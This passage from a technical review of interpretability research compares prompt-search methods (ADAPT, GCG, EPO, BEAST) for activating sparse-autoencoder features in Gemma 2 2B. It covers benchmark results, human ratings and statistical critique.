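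Suppose the groups' best scores are 50, 20 and 5, and their best new candidates score 51, 26 and 9. ADAPT gives the free slots to the candidates that improve most on their group's best score. The candidate with 26 therefore comes first, with a gain of 6, and the one with 51 comes last, with a gain of 1, though it would come first in a ranking by score.

A search that keeps the ten best prompts overall can quickly lose variety. If one prompt contains a trigger and scores 50 while the rest score 20, almost any variant that preserves the trigger will also score above 20. Within a few rounds, these variants fill all ten places, displacing even a prompt that was two swaps away from a trigger that would score 80. In ADAPT, they can displace only prompts in their own group, unless the user sets a point at which the groups merge and all prompts compete.

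Unlike the diversity term for images, ADAPT doesn't penalize similarity, so all three groups may arrive at the same words, as they should for a feature that fires on a single token. Agreement between groups is better evidence of what the feature responds to than agreement between prompts with a common ancestor, because each group found the words separately.

The fluency penalty starts close to zero and grows during the run:

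$$\lambda_r = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(r - r_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the round number, $r_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the penalty grows fastest, and $s$ sets how sudden the change is. The benchmark used $\lambda_{\max} = 3$. If, for example, $r_{\text{mid}}$ is 15 and $s$ is 0.5, the penalty strength is 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search can therefore pass through very odd text in early rounds, and the penalty mostly affects which variants survive in later rounds. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest raw activation, regardless of fluency.

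### The benchmark on 486 features

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT, GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. As in ContextBench, the features varied in density, locality and vocabulary diversity. BEAST is a beam search that uses no gradients and only adds tokens to the end of the prompt. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% and BEAST on 56.4%. These comparisons used raw activations and gave no credit for fluency.

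GCG and BEAST often failed on different features. GCG did better in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT begins much like BEAST and continues much like GCG. Its results were steadier across layers than either method's, and it rarely failed on a feature where GCG had succeeded. Combining the two kinds of search is therefore a likely source of ADAPT's advantage.

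ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two features at the same position, using the norm that Shabalin and colleagues chose for this purpose. Some pairs fail because two features that each require a particular token usually can't both fire on the same token. Pairs with at least one broad feature were easier. For a feature about the Marvel films and another about magnets, the search produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", presumably after the character Tony Stark.

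### How reliable the gradient shortlist is

GCG uses the gradient to predict which swaps are worth testing. To check these predictions, Cardoso and colleagues used saved GCG runs on 50 features of varied difficulty. For each feature, they took the prompts that had ended with the highest and lowest activations, and generated 128 new swaps for the prompts along each of these runs. Half came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and half from the model's own predictions. For every swap that raised the activation, they recorded the new token's rank by gradient.

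Tokens near the bottom of the 1,024-token shortlist produced almost as many improvements as those near the top. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient occasionally ranked an exceptionally good swap near the top.

The gradient seems to be a useful coarse filter but a poor guide to the order of the tokens that pass it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist contains only the best 0.4% by gradient, and ranking tokens that all look promising is harder than finding them. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradients produced more improvements. GCG uses the gradient mainly as a filter, so the poor ranking within the shortlist is a less serious problem than it sounds.

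Many of the helpful swaps from the model's predictions ranked near the top of the gradient order, but many others ranked near the very bottom. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, perhaps partly because the model suggests punctuation often. GCG would not have tried them, because it drew only from the top 512 tokens. Its shortlist therefore unintentionally filters out some punctuation, with the same risk of missing a real trigger as a deliberate filter. ADAPT has another way to reach these tokens because it also tries swaps from the model's predictions.

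### Different results from the same starting prompt

Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by the model and one made of random tokens. Of the six starting prompts in the main benchmark, these two had produced the highest and lowest average activations.

The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same start was 0.20 of the dataset maximum, or 12 units of activation for a feature whose maximum is 60. The gap comes entirely from the random choice of candidates, since the feature, method and starting text were the same. Thompson and colleagues had seen a wide spread between runs on their "example" neuron, but each run began with a different random prompt.

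The model-written prompt led to higher activations in 62% of comparisons. This advantage is modest, and one prompt of each kind is too few to establish that natural text is generally a better starting point.

Because chance matters so much, several short attempts can be more useful than one long one. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of finding the trigger, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds is

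$$P = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.3$, this gives 30% for one attempt, 66% for three and 88% for six. The calculation assumes that splitting the same computing time among more attempts doesn't make each one much weaker.

GCG also had this protection in the benchmark. It optimized six prompts in parallel, each keeping its own best candidate, and only the highest final activation counted. ADAPT had three groups, so its lead over GCG can't come simply from having more separate attempts. The way it starts, the way it changes prompts and the number of prompts it keeps in each group are more plausible explanations. The comparison with EPO is different, because EPO's six prompts all belonged to one population.

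### What the raters thought

Cardoso and colleagues had people rate prompts for 60 features. They took the 50 mostly difficult features and added ten with an activation ratio above 1, to test whether prompts with very high activations are understandable. For each feature, three raters saw a prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a constant fluency penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and one from ADAPT, in random order. They also saw a written explanation of the feature and its strongest dataset examples. They then rated each prompt from 1 to 5:

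- 1: The prompt has no discernible pattern.
- 2: It is in the right general area, but the pattern is not discernible.
- 3: The pattern is understandable with the explanation and examples, but not from the prompt alone.
- 4: The pattern is clear but differs from the examples, for instance because it is in another language.
- 5: The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They agreed fairly well, but not closely enough to make a small difference between methods convincing.

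For GCG's prompts, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, so differences in activation account for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Nearly all prompts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. On these features, search without a fluency penalty mainly failed by stalling and seldom produced high-scoring prompts that made no sense.

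The correlation might be lower in a representative sample. Adding ten successes to a set of mostly difficult features widens the range of activations, which tends to strengthen a correlation. The raters also knew what each feature was supposed to detect, which would have helped them spot a relevant word among gibberish.

The fluency penalty did not significantly improve the ratings and, if anything, made very high and very low ratings slightly less common. A penalty strength of 1 may have been too weak for the 50 difficult features, which came from late layers with high activations. However, stronger penalties had lowered the activations on the same features.

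ADAPT's prompts received significantly better ratings ($p < 10^{-8}$), but this value probably exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between pairs by size and adds up ranks. With 60 pairs, the sum can't exceed $60 \times 61 / 2 = 1{,}830$, yet they report 4,459.5. They must have pooled ratings, probably by counting each rater's judgement of each feature separately, which gives 180 pairs. Those pairs aren't independent, because three raters judged the same prompts. But even if the raters had always agreed, so that the 180 pairs carried only as much information as 60, the $p$-value would be roughly 0.001, and the improvement on these features is probably real.

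### What might explain ADAPT's better ratings

The simplest explanation for ADAPT's better ratings is that its prompts activated the features more strongly. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, so any method that reaches higher activations by stalling less often should get better ratings too. Comparing GCG and ADAPT prompts with similar activation ratios would show whether ADAPT also makes prompts clearer in some other way. Cardoso and colleagues did not report that comparison.

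They also did not remove ADAPT's components one at a time. They could have isolated the effect of the groups by running ADAPT with all its prompts in one group and the same number of candidates, and the effect of the fluency penalty by setting $\lambda_{\max}$ to zero. The test of GCG with a penalty doesn't isolate the effect of ADAPT's penalty, because GCG's was constant from the beginning, while ADAPT's grows late and becomes three times as strong.

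The choice of features favoured ADAPT. The researchers defined a feature's difficulty as the inverse of GCG's average activation ratio over all rounds and all six prompts. They took 27 of the 50 features from the hardest two fifths and 13 from the easiest two fifths. All 50 came from the last three layers in the benchmark, where GCG was weakest and beam search did relatively well. ADAPT's advantage in ratings would probably be smaller across all 486 features.

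One of the raters was an author, and random order offers limited protection against bias if the methods have recognizable styles. GCG's prompts often mix languages, scripts and fragments of words, whereas ADAPT builds its starting prompts from the model's predictions. A rater familiar with both methods might often guess which one produced a prompt. An agreement of 0.65 suggests that the author's ratings did not differ greatly from the other raters', but separate results for the two outside raters would be better evidence.

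A more basic problem is that a prompt must match the dataset examples to get the top rating. A prompt that reveals a feature's response to another language can get at most a 4 if the examples don't show that response, although such discoveries are a main reason to search. Some prompts that activate a feature more strongly than any example may do so because they contain something new.

The researchers also wrote the explanations, because the patterns behind some features are hard to infer from examples. The ratings therefore measure whether someone can recognize a known pattern in a prompt. Testing whether prompts help people discover a pattern would require raters to see only the prompts, write an explanation, and use it to predict which new sentences activate the feature. Borowski and colleagues had used this kind of prediction task for image models.

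### Why GCG beats EPO here and loses in ContextBench

GCG beat EPO on most features in Cardoso and colleagues' benchmark, but EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in ContextBench. Both benchmarks used SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, so a difference in models doesn't explain the conflicting results.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) made a third comparison. They gave GCG and EPO almost the same number of candidates and found little difference between them. They mainly studied another way to produce activating text and did not test ADAPT.

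| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues | De Schamphelaere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | six separate prompts | one prompt, three runs | one prompt |
| EPO | one population of six | population of eight, three runs | one population of three |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10 (EPO: 8 to 15) | 36 | 32 |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 | 150 (EPO: 300) |
| Scored position | last | highest | highest |
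| Limits on cross-entropy | none | 3 to 9 | none |
| Higher scores | GCG | EPO | about equal |

The number of separate attempts probably matters most. In the ADAPT benchmark, GCG made six independent attempts to find the trigger, while EPO used one population, whose members tend to become variants of the same prompt. GCG didn't have this advantage in ContextBench, where EPO may have tested eight times as many candidates because it kept eight prompts to GCG's one.

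When Graham and colleagues used the mean activation over the prompt as the target in ContextBench, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features, reversing the earlier result. The number of GCG outputs also rose from 306 to 2,391, or from three per feature to about 23, while EPO's rose only from 838 to 1,196. Because the benchmark compares each method's best acceptable output, the extra outputs alone could have produced much of the reversal.

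Scoring the last position may also have favoured GCG in the ADAPT benchmark. A feature that fires on one word needs that word to come last. Six separate GCG prompts can end in six different tokens, while most members of an EPO population descended from one prompt may share the same final token. EPO also inserts and deletes tokens, and a change at the end can remove a good final token. In ContextBench, a trigger could be anywhere in a 36-token prompt, so losing one position mattered less. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the scored position.

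In ContextBench, the limits on cross-entropy excluded more than half of GCG's outputs, but EPO also led without those limits. The ADAPT benchmark counted only activation, which put EPO at a disadvantage instead. EPO used six penalty strengths from 0.1 to 15, so part of its search went to fluent prompts that were unlikely to reach the highest activation.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared GCG and EPO using nearly the same number of candidates per target, 76,800 for GCG and 76,500 for EPO. The targets were 64 vectors from the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B, recorded while the model read web pages. For each target, the methods searched for text that would produce a vector pointing in the same direction. Both maximized cosine similarity, and GCG scored 0.034 higher than EPO, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.067.

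GCG's small lead disappeared when the researchers subtracted the model's average vector from both the target and the prompt's vector. The average similarity was then 0.390 for GCG and 0.396 for EPO. Vectors in the residual stream have a large component in common, so even unrelated texts can have similar vectors. Part of GCG's lead may therefore have come from matching this common component rather than anything specific to the target. Neither search had maximized the corrected score, so the test doesn't show how well either would do when maximizing it.

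EPO's text was far more fluent than GCG's. Its average cross-entropy was 4.9, while GCG's was 13.2, about as high as for random tokens. But EPO took 3.4 times as much computing time. In that time, GCG could have made about three attempts and might have outperformed EPO. These targets also differ from SAE features, because each vector combines everything the model represents at one position.

### Strong activations and narrow explanations

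No later study in 2026 appears to have repeated the ADAPT benchmark or its human ratings. However, work by De Schamphelaere and colleagues gives reason to doubt that high activation is a sign of a good explanation. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that activates it, instead of searching separately for every target. In the final stage of training, the copy's reward rose with the similarity between that direction and the vectors its text produced in the original model.

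On the 64 vectors, a single text from this generator averaged 0.75 on the corrected similarity, well above GCG and EPO. Both prompt searches also scored below the best passage from 10 million tokens of web text, which averaged about 0.56. The researchers did not run GCG on the SAE features in their main evaluation. GCG scored higher than the generator in an earlier test on other features, so it is still unclear which works better for SAE features.

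They then tested the generator on 512 SAE features. With eight texts per feature, at least one activated the feature 89% of the time, and the best exceeded the highest activation in the 10 million tokens 31% of the time. For the rarest quarter of features, at least one of the eight texts activated the feature only 62% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for the rest. Features that stall a prompt search because they fire on very few tokens may therefore be difficult for a trained generator too.

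To test the generated texts as explanations, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from 16 of them. Another model used the description to decide which unseen passages would activate the feature. Descriptions based on the generated texts identified 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary passages. The descriptions based on generated texts were accurate but too narrow, and they were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature.

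The researchers blame the gap on a lack of variety in the generated texts. By their measure, eight generated texts were equivalent to 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for ordinary passages. Their training reward had no term for diversity. Choosing the most varied texts from a larger set afterwards did not close the gap, perhaps because the set lacked some of the triggers.

Cardoso and colleagues' ratings would not reveal this problem, because raters judged each prompt separately. Three prompts could all get a 5 while showing the same small part of what a feature detects. ADAPT's groups might help, since they encourage variety during the search rather than afterwards. To test this, a researcher could write one description from the best prompt from each of the three groups and another from three prompts in the same group, then compare how many activating passages each description identifies.
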